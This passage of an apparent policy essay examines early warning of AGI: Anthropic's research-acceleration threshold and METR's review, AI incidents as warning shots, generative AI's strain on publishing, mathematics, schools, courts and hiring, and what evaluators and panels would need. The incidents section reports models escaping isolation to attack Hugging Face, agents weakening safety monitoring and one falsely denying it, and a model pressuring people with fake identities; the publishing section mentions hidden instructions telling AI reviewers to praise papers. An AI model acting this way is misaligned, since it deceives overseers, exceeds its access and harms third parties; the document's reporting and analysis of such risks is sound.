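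METR, which had calculated 1.97 from the private figures, objected that the public version understated the acceleration. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR did not accuse Anthropic of concealing a definite crossing, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models of 15 July had not crossed the threshold. The day after the review, Cotra wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had now crossed it.

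These people disagreed over a difference that nobody can measure. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up extended well above and below two, so an estimate of 1.97 doesn't establish which side of two the true value is on. A threshold of 1.5 or 2.5 would have caused the same difficulty when the estimate came near it. A company that waits until it is sure the threshold has been crossed will usually act late, but if it acts on the first plausible estimate, it will sometimes act unnecessarily.

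Counting expectations as well as observations allows an earlier warning, because benchmark scores show how productive research was some months ago, when the model was being developed. A company that waited for the scores would be making a safety decision about work it had already done. But outsiders can't check a forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't communicate because of the company's redactions.

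Developers may be caught off guard even when they monitor their own progress. Anthropic has told investors that it failed to identify a past acceleration until afterwards, although it tracked AI's share of its code and research more closely than outsiders could. Clymer and colleagues thought such a surprise unlikely because companies can track this share. Anthropic's experience gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that people at the centre of a project may not see what is happening, even though these insiders expected AGI early.

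Very little visibly changed after the declaration. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said that it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. Under its policy, it plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also aims to become better than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined at finding ways around its own safeguards.

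These measures would make fast research safer, but none would slow it down. Anthropic lists more demanding steps separately, as recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The pause in releasing its next model may also be a response to the threshold, but the link is unclear.

Nobody outside Anthropic had the power to declare the threshold met. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it made no redactions. METR's November reviewers had far more access, but they too could only give an opinion. If they had disagreed with Anthropic, the company would have acted on its own view.

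### Incidents as warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of a catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. Many people who doubt that forecasts or test scores will get governments to act think an incident will, because it has a date, a victim and often a culprit.

There were several warnings in 2026. The best known is the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

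OpenAI has published other cases of its agents misbehaving. Fortune counted 19 by mid-October, most from May or June. ABC News reported two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Other companies' models have caused alarm too. Britain's AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project.

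In June an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in Australia. The government learned of it only in September. At the recent pace, AI's time horizon would have nearly doubled in between. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reported in November that his government was planning a crackdown on AI.

These incidents did lead to action. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and began rewriting its rules. It now wants governments to require developers, the companies that run their models, and users to meet security standards. Before the incidents, a minister proposing such rules would have had to argue from hypothetical cases.

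But the responses mostly dealt with the kind of failure that had just occurred. Better isolation and monitoring protect against agents that break into computer systems, and would be useful in other emergencies too. They don't help a government measure how fast AI research is going or prepare for the consequences. Cotra considers METR's finding about Anthropic much more important than the Hugging Face attack. Yet OpenAI could respond to the attack by repairing particular faults, whereas METR's finding involved no victim and had no single fix.

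Minor incidents can also reassure people. A breach that does little harm may be taken as a sign that the next could be much worse, or as evidence that the safeguards held well enough. The second conclusion becomes more tempting as incidents accumulate without a disaster, and companies give later ones less attention. Waiting for a warning shot also works only if a small failure comes before a large one. That is likely for careless agents, which make mistakes often, but less likely for a system that can recognise a test and conceal what it is doing.

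### Public warnings from scientists

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, also warned the public directly, calling for a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would be. A manager could formally approve a thousand changes a day on an AI's recommendation without understanding any of them.

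In 2026 many of the warnings came from people building the systems. SiliconANGLE mentions an open letter in which prominent AI researchers warned about recursive self-improvement. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI has urged governments to "act urgently" and says it will publish proposals for pacing development of the most capable models. After METR's assessment, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, publicly agreed with many of the conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much.

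Unlike the people in the smoke experiment, these experts have said openly that they are worried, but they have also carried on working. A member of the public who looks to them for guidance therefore gets conflicting evidence, since their words suggest an emergency and their behaviour suggests that it is safe to continue. The actors in the experiment said almost nothing about the smoke, and their calm behaviour was enough to keep nine out of ten students from reporting it.

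The scientists answer that stopping alone would only leave the work to less careful rivals. This could well be true, and it is consistent with asking for rules that bind everyone, but a company with no intention of stopping would say the same thing. Warnings are more convincing when the speaker gives something up. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra and pay for extra monitoring is better evidence of its concern than its call for government action, which requires little of it until a government responds.

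Governments have responded mostly with voluntary measures. The White House accord of September, for example, sets deadlines for hiring auditors but does not require a company to slow down if an auditor finds that its research is accelerating.

### Automatic triggers or judgement

If companies and governments tend to reconsider their plans when an alarm goes off, they could try to make the response automatic. Sarma and colleagues advise against using indicators as such "trip wires". They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

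The events of 2026 support them on the first two points. Experts with access to the same private data could not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July, and OpenAI began to rewrite its framework as soon as a model came close to the highest level. False alarms are another reason for caution. In the earlier example, an alarm that was right 30% of the time would justify an automatic response only if, when the alarm was real, the response prevented harm worth more than 3.3 times its cost. A security review might easily pass that test, but a halt to all AI research would need a much stronger argument.

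But discretion also has drawbacks. Anthropic wrote its threshold, measured its own progress, decided when it had met the threshold and is now deciding how to respond. Even an honest company in that position has strong incentives to conclude that an expensive response is unnecessary. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. A company that makes exceptions whenever a crossing seems harmless is relying on its own judgement, which it could have done without a threshold.

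Leaving the decision to a company's judgment also takes time. Almost 17 weeks passed between 15 July and Anthropic's declaration. In the earlier example, AGI arrives 26 weeks after the first clear sign. If the July models had been that sign, only about nine weeks would have been left when the company began to evaluate the implications.

Sarma and colleagues accept some advance commitments, since they want explicit triggers for reassessing plans. Such triggers could also apply to other steps that take little effort and save time, such as notifying the government, admitting an outside evaluator, preserving records and setting a date by which named people must decide what to do. People would still decide on the more demanding steps, but they could not postpone the decision indefinitely.

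A trigger for notifying the government can be set below the level that worries people, because a false alarm would do little harm. Suppose the law had required a developer to notify its government confidentially once any of its main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.8 or more. The figures in Anthropic's private report would have met that condition in August, about three months before the company told its investors. The government could have sent evaluators then, without first agreeing that AGI was near.

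## What generative AI has already done to institutions

A government that gets early warning of AGI will need courts, universities, journals and employers to adjust in the time available. These institutions have had some practice since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has disrupted much of their ordinary work.

In the mildest cases, an institution does the same job under the same rules, but its members work longer hours. If that isn't enough, it changes its rules. In the worst case, it fails at its function, meaning that mistakes become so common that people can't rely on it. Readers can no longer assume that a competent person has checked a published paper, for example, or employers can no longer assume that a graduate has learned anything. One bad paper or court judgment is not a failure, since journals and courts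 made mistakes long before 2022.

### Scientific publishing

Nobody can reliably tell whether AI wrote a particular paper, but researchers can estimate how much of a whole literature was written with its help. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delves", which suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release. If words from a set like this would normally appear in 10% of abstracts and now appear in 23%, scientists probably used AI on at least 13% of them. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) applied this method to about 15 million abstracts and concluded that AI was used on at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Much of this use is harmless, because many scientists use AI to correct their English.

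AI-written peer reviews are more worrying, since a reviewer who passes a paper to a chatbot isn't giving the judgment the editor asked for. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. For the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, the company Pangram classed 21% of about 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Pangram sells AI detection, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The figure is also a poor guide to other fields, because machine learning researchers use AI more than most scientists do.

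Reviewers also have more to read. The machine learning conference ICLR received about 7,300 submissions for 2024 and about 19,500 for 2026. The field was growing anyway, but AI probably contributed. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists who started using AI then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the main repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on two other repositories. Some of them might have become more productive without it. Sophisticated writing had also been a sign of a good paper, but it stopped being one among papers written with AI. Editors therefore have more submissions to sort and have lost a quick way to sort them.

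Publishers, conferences and preprint servers have changed their rules in response to generative AI. Most journals refuse to list AI as an author and ask authors to disclose how they used it. ICLR can reject a paper whose authors conceal heavy use of AI. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere, because its volunteer moderators could no longer keep up with the number submitted.

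Besides changing its rules, peer review at AI conferences has begun to fail at part of its function. The detection company GPTZero found invented references in about 50 of the nearly 5,000 papers (about 1%) accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, another large AI conference. An invented reference doesn't make a result false, but it means that neither the authors nor several reviewers looked it up. In the same year, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to praise the paper. Authors would have no reason to do this unless they expected reviewers to break the rules.

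### Mathematics and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had much less time to adjust. In early 2026 a group of them tested AI on research-level problems. Scientific American quoted one mathematician who had expected public models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions and would have found ten very surprising. The results were about as modest as he expected.

On 1 August OpenAI posted ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each problem but did not disclose how many others it had spent that much on without solving them. On 28 August the company began training a new model. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems,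 at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

OpenAI released the results on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

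Producing a paper thus took far less effort than reading one. If two referees spent 40 hours each on every manuscript, the refereeing would take 57,760 hours, or about 32 years of one person's working time. The release came about nine weeks after the ten results in August and 15 days after OpenAI announced that it had solved more than 100 problems. Journals often take many months to referee a single mathematics paper, so for them the release was sudden.

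The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. There were no further withdrawals in the next five weeks.

Computer-checked proofs reduced the burden on referees. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and none of the withdrawn papers had any. If referees could skip every paper with Lean code, the 32 years would fall to about 18.

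But Lean only checks the theorem stated in the code, and a person still has to confirm that it is the theorem claimed in the paper. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Comparing the two statements takes much less time than refereeing a proof, but by mid-November nobody had done it systematically.

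Mathematicians had two kinds of preparation. Volunteers had spent years building Lean's library of proven mathematics, mostly for reasons unrelated to a release like this. The second kind was improvised. When OpenAI asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board, they instead set up an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which asked the profession for advice and received over 600 replies.

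The group's recommendations, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), appeared one week before the release. They ask AI companies to:

- cite the earlier work that a proof draws on, and write it up readably;
- publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- explain how they chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve;
- place the results in a repository that no AI company controls;
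- help pay for people to understand the results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It disclosed the number of problems attempted, which it had not done in August. But it put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promises better citations and clearer writing only for future releases. AGMAI could advise the company but had no power to delay it.

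More help came after the release. On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt. A week later, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less credit for being first to prove a result, and more for explaining proofs, posing new questions and checking proofs by computer. It also suggests that departments might let job applicants omit future research plans, presumably because AI could make those plans obsolete. The report acknowledges that these changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

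Some of the damage is harder to repair with new rules. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes led to a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the underlying question is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If they decide they can't, they may also share less with one another. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports translating mathematics into computer-checkable form but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

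So far mathematicians have faced extra burdens and begun to change their rules. Whether mathematics is failing depends on what it is for. If its function is to establish which theorems are true, it is doing better than ever. AGMAI argues that its function also includes human understanding, and by that standard hundreds of the new results are unfinished.

### Education

Teachers lost the take-home essay as a convenient way to assess students. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written answers to online exams at the University of Reading under the names of invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of these submissions and, on average, graded them higher than real students' answers. An employer can therefore learn little from such an exam grade about a student who was willing to cheat.

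It is hard to say how many students use AI to cheat. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, 88% of undergraduates said they had used AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier, but many had used it in ways their universities allow, such as to explain a concept. Students already had plenty of ways to cheat before ChatGPT's release, and *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of American high school students who admitted to cheating hardly changed in the months after it.

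Universities responded mainly by changing their rules. Some returned to handwritten and oral exams, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of exam booklets at the University of California, Berkeley, had risen 80% in two years. The University of Sydney divided its assessments into supervised ones, where teachers control the use of AI, and open ones, where students may use it. Both approaches take staff time, and neither helps much in assessing skills that take weeks to demonstrate, such as writing a dissertation.

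Even honest use of AI can interfere with learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment that gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice, but 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

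Three randomised trials of AI tutors had conflicting results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress and would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning site Khan Academy, and found small gains that were about the same with an AI tutor as without one. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

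The trials differed in ways that may explain much of this. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. The university students may have relied on their tutor as the Turkish students relied on the ordinary chatbot, though the difference in grades isn't enough to establish that. Google was also testing its own product. The strongest students in Sierra Leone gained the most, so a tutor that raises the average may also widen the gaps between students.

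Unsupervised written assessment no longer works in many subjects, while schools and universities as a whole have borne extra costs and changed their rules. The evidence on learning is too mixed to say whether teaching has become better or worse.

### Courts

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. By December 2025 it contained more than 700, about 90% of them from that year, and it has grown since. It includes only the cases that a court noticed, but these are a very small share of all cases, since courts in the United States alone handle millions a year.

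Judges have increased the penalties for lawyers who file fabricated citations generated by AI. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. Two months earlier, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. England's High Court has warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings.

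Courts are well placed to deal with this problem because anyone with access to a legal database can check a citation in a minute or two. They have mostly taken on the extra work and added some rules, such as requiring lawyers to certify that they have checked AI's output.

But judges can miss false citations too. In 2025 Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order because it relied on nonexistent cases that had apparently come from a lawyer's draft. Two federal judges later withdrew orders containing errors and acknowledged that their staff had used AI. An appeal corrected the mistake in Georgia, but only because the losing party had the money or persistence to bring it.

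### Entry-level work

Employers train beginners by giving them simple tasks, and AI does many of those tasks well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. A later version of the paper put the fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed level or grew. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

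The comparison accounts for anything that affects all workers at a company equally, such as a fall in sales, but it can't fully exclude a shock that fell mainly on young programmers across many companies. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began to cut back in 2022 as interest rates rose, before ChatGPT was released.

By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The study linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations with official records of pay and hours, and its estimates ruled out average changes of more than about 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time.

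Both results could be right. If people aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation and their employment falls by 13%, total employment falls by only 1.3%, which could easily go unnoticed in an average across all ages. Danish employers may also have reacted differently from American ones. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by economists at Anthropic, reported a result between the two. Unemployment had not risen noticeably in the most exposed occupations, but hiring of young people into them had slowed by about 14%, though that estimate was barely statistically significant.

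These studies mostly describe AI that is now far out of date. They suggest that employers have so far changed whom they hire more than how many people they employ. A single company would not see this as a failure, because it can hire experienced staff whom other companies have trained. If every company relies on others to train staff, the profession will run short of experienced people years later.

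### The argument that AI destroys institutions

Some critics think such harms follow from the way AI works and will not go away as institutions adapt. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, as distinct from organisations such as particular courts and hospitals. They think the design of AI encourages three habits that institutions can't survive.

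The first is handing skilled work over to AI. Hartzog and Silbey argue that this harms the institution even when the AI is right, because people lose practice and stop passing on what they know. When the AI is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the mistake.

AI also hides decisions that people ought to argue about. If software rejects a medical claim, the patient may learn only that the bill has gone up. People can't challenge or improve a rule they can't see, so the rule stops adapting and loses legitimacy. A machine has nothing to lose, so it can't show the courage of an employee who defies an order. One example of such courage is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a system error.

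Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. People who are used to flattering chatbots get less practice at handling disagreement, and colleagues lose respect for one another. They cite a survey on "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. About half of the recipients thought less of the sender's ability, and 42% found the sender less trustworthy.

Parts of this argument fit the evidence well. Without the chatbot, the Turkish students did worse than students who had never used it, and companies that stop hiring beginners also stop passing on what their staff know. AI-written peer reviews remove a judgment that the institution depends on. They also support Hartzog and Silbey's reply to proposals for safeguards, that people under pressure take shortcuts whatever the rules say.

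Other parts have aged badly. Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI "can only look backwards" and rarely produces truly original ideas is hard to reconcile with a model that solves problems which had defeated mathematicians for decades. Their point holds up better for sciences that need new experiments, because reasoning can't replace data that nobody has collected.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that they never say what they are comparing AI with. In his abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says they seem to measure AI against how institutions should work. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all. The same reasoning applies to a school in Sierra Leone with too few teachers. Perlman's school has embraced AI, and he used Claude to draft his response, as the legal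 scholar Paul Horwitz notes in a review for Jotwell, but neither fact weakens the objection.

Horwitz thinks the decline began before generative AI. Public trust in institutions had been falling for years, and their leaders had often given in to pressure instead of defending their rules. His example is the *New York Times*, which in 2020 let staff from other departments help force out the editor of its opinion pages. On this view, AI speeds up a decline that has other causes. Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions were already fragile, and fragile institutions may be less able to survive the strain AI adds.

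Institutions can also adapt by changing their purpose. Hartzog and Silbey mention the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio. It turned to birth defects and infant mortality after a vaccine had largely brought polio under control. The mathematicians at Harvard propose a similar change, with less credit for discovery and more for explanation. Refusing to adapt can be worse. Horwitz recalls that a strike by New York typesetters against computers didn't stop the technology but helped close four newspapers.

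The evidence since 2022 better supports the claim that AI weakens institutions than the claim that it destroys them. In each field, people noticed the damage and responded, but incompletely and sometimes too late to help those affected.

### How far these cases predict the response to AGI

The speed of these responses is useful evidence for planners.

| Institution | First clear sign | First response | Later response |
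|---|---|---|---|
| The journal *Science* | ChatGPT, November 2022 | January 2023: bans AI-written text | November 2023: allows it with disclosure |
| New York City schools | ChatGPT, November 2022 | January 2023: block ChatGPT | May 2023: lift the block |
| American courts | News of invented citations, May 2023 | May 2023: a Texas judge requires lawyers to certify that they checked AI's work | July 2025: an Alabama judge removes lawyers from a case |
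| Mathematics | OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | September 2026: recommendations to AI companies | October 2026: proposals on hiring and credit |

All four institutions first responded within about two months, well within the 26 weeks between the first sign and AGI in the earlier example. But two of them began with bans that they reversed within a year, and the courts took over two years to move from certificates to removing lawyers. Institutions facing AGI will therefore probably act quickly and crudely at first, and they may not have time for a second attempt.

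Institutions also coped better where they could easily check AI's work. A false citation takes minutes to detect, and the proof assistant Lean can check a long proof without a referee. Teachers and editors have no such check for essays or peer reviews, so they had to restrict how people produce them.

The comparison with AGI is too optimistic, because most of these institutions adapted by asking people to do something AI couldn't yet do or wasn't allowed to do, such as examining students in person or explaining a proof. AGI would leave fewer such tasks. In Korinek's model, economic output today depends on capital K and labour L, but after AGI it depends on K and L + M, where M is machines that can do anything a worker can. People and machines are then interchangeable, and no task is left that only people can do. The model also assumes capable robots, so it describes a later stage than AGI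 as defined here. Machines could also do much of the extra checking, provided that institutions had grounds to trust them.

Most of the mistakes could also be undone. OpenAI withdrew three papers in a day, and New York unblocked a website. But a government that reacted badly to a stolen model, or to one that had escaped its developer's control, might not be able to undo its decision. The shocks also hit different fields at different times, so a foundation could spend $15 million on mathematicians alone. AGI would put pressure on courts, schools, employers and ministries at once, and they would compete for the same experts.

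The mathematicians' experience is probably the closest to a sudden arrival, but their circumstances were unusually favourable. The profession is small, much of its work can be checked by computer, and nobody came to harm while referees caught up. OpenAI also chose to give mathematicians some notice, announcing its results before releasing them and asking for advice. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI comes within a few years, institutions may not have time for much of the preparation they need. A profession with no notice would have to rely on whatever it had already built, as mathematicians relied on Lean.

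## What scientists would need to prepare

Like the Lean library, most of what scientists could contribute to a warning of AGI takes longer to build than the warning would allow.

### Tests that are ready before the models

METR, a small organisation, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete, called time horizons. According to METR, evaluating one model takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs could finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check any run in which the model may have cheated. METR also skips some models. In mid-2026, the recent models without a published time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A two-week delay would matter little if the lead time were 26 weeks. Gaps in coverage are worse, because outsiders may mistake a pause in testing for a pause in progress.

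Longer tasks would make the measurements more precise. When METR roughly doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Much of this gain disappeared with the next model, Opus 4.6. Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for it and quoted a METR researcher's warning that the measurement was "extremely noisy". If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

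Time is a bigger obstacle than money. At $200 an hour, the 15,000 hours needed to time people on 30 month-long tasks would cost $3 million. In late 2025 METR said that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026, and it has since raised far more. But nobody can time a year-long task in less than a year. If the horizon keeps growing at the fast pace from 40 hours in September 2026, it will reach a working year in about May 2028, so people would have to start year-long tasks by May 2027 for their times to be ready by then.

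Evaluators also need access to old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new tasks, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Without old models, researchers can't tell whether a high score on a new test reflects a better model or an easier test. Companies could solve this cheaply by keeping retired models available to evaluators.

Scientists have to keep test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but they can publish their methods so that other scientists can find mistakes. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the most capable models and is not releasing it publicly. By contrast, METR publishes its analysis code and data, which let outsiders recalculate its time horizons. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's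 failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, and asked METR for further data to test a remaining source of bias.

Scientists would also need to test often. If they test once a year, a change will go unnoticed for six months on average, which is the whole lead time in the 26-week example. Monthly tests would cut the average delay to about two weeks. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring to resemble quantitative finance, where analysts follow many imperfect signals in real time and watch for breaks in a trend. Frequent monitoring would be easiest with tests that a computer can grade. Tests of judgement need human graders, and Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

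### Forecasts that people can check

Forecasting models get less outside scrutiny than METR's measurements. Sarma and colleagues write that influential models usually come from a single team or person, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Cotra's model based on the brain attracted thoughtful criticism but few competing models. A funder could pay a second team to rebuild each influential model from its written description and publish any differences in the results.

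Some outsiders already compare forecasts with new data. Naam estimated that the time horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google. The measures differ too much for his estimate to refute the scenario, but its authors now have a specific gap to explain.

Tournaments can test forecasters if the questions resolve within about six to 24 months. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 60%, they score 0.01 and 0.16 if it happens, and 0.81 and 0.36 if it doesn't. The forecaster with the lowest average score over many questions wins.

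The Forecasting Research Institute already runs panels of this kind. They would be more useful for early warning if they included more questions about the steps that lead to AGI, such as whether an outside evaluator will find that AI has completed a research project without help. The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated. In a year of fast progress, an optimist may be right about 50 benchmarks for the same reason, so the 50 results provide little more evidence of skill than a handful would. Organisers can reduce this problem by including questions on adoption, revenue and research automation, and by repeating the tournament. A tournament that opened in January 2027 would settle its six-month questions that July, but its 24-month questions would settle too late to help if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027.

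### How fast international panels can report

Governments can't read every evaluation and forecast, so they ask panels of scientists to summarise the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which involves more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Bengio also co-chairs a separate United Nations panel of 40 experts from all regions.

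| Publication | Date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, first update | 15 October 2025 | About nine months after the first report |
| Second update | 25 November 2025 | Six weeks after the first update |
| Second annual report | 3 February 2026 | Ten weeks after the second update |
| UN panel's preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | Four months after the panel first met |
| UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack | 21 September 2026 | About two months after the attack |
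| UN panel's next annual report | For a meeting in May 2027 | About ten months after the preliminary report |

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the updates are meant to give policymakers timely evidence without lowering the report's standards. The UN panel's main reports are annual too. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. On that estimate, task complexity will grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the panel's two main reports.

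An annual cycle still helps establish facts that many governments will accept, but it is far too slow for a warning. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. The panel can publish short briefs on urgent matters, and it released the one on Hugging Face as an unedited advance version.

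Reporting faster leaves less time to consult governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want advice that takes account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Governments could reconcile these needs by agreeing beforehand on the rules for raising an alarm and leaving scientists to apply them.

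### What a volcano alert offers as a model

Volcanologists work this way. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began on 2 April 1991. American scientists joined their Philippine colleagues later that month, bringing portable instruments. They could come quickly because the United States had set up a standing team for volcanic crises in 1986, after an eruption in Colombia killed about 23,000 people. In May the scientists at Pinatubo adopted a five-level scale. The last column of the table illustrates how a similar scale might work for research automation.

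| Level | Meaning at Pinatubo | Possible equivalent for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low unrest, no eruption imminent | AI helps researchers, but the pace has not measurably changed |
| 2 | Moderate unrest with signs of magma | One indicator implies a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest, eruption possible within two weeks | Two independent methods imply a doubling, mostly because of AI |
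| 4 | Intense unrest, eruption possible within 24 hours | The speed-up keeps growing, and AI completes whole research cycles |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Evaluators find that a system meets a stated definition of AGI |

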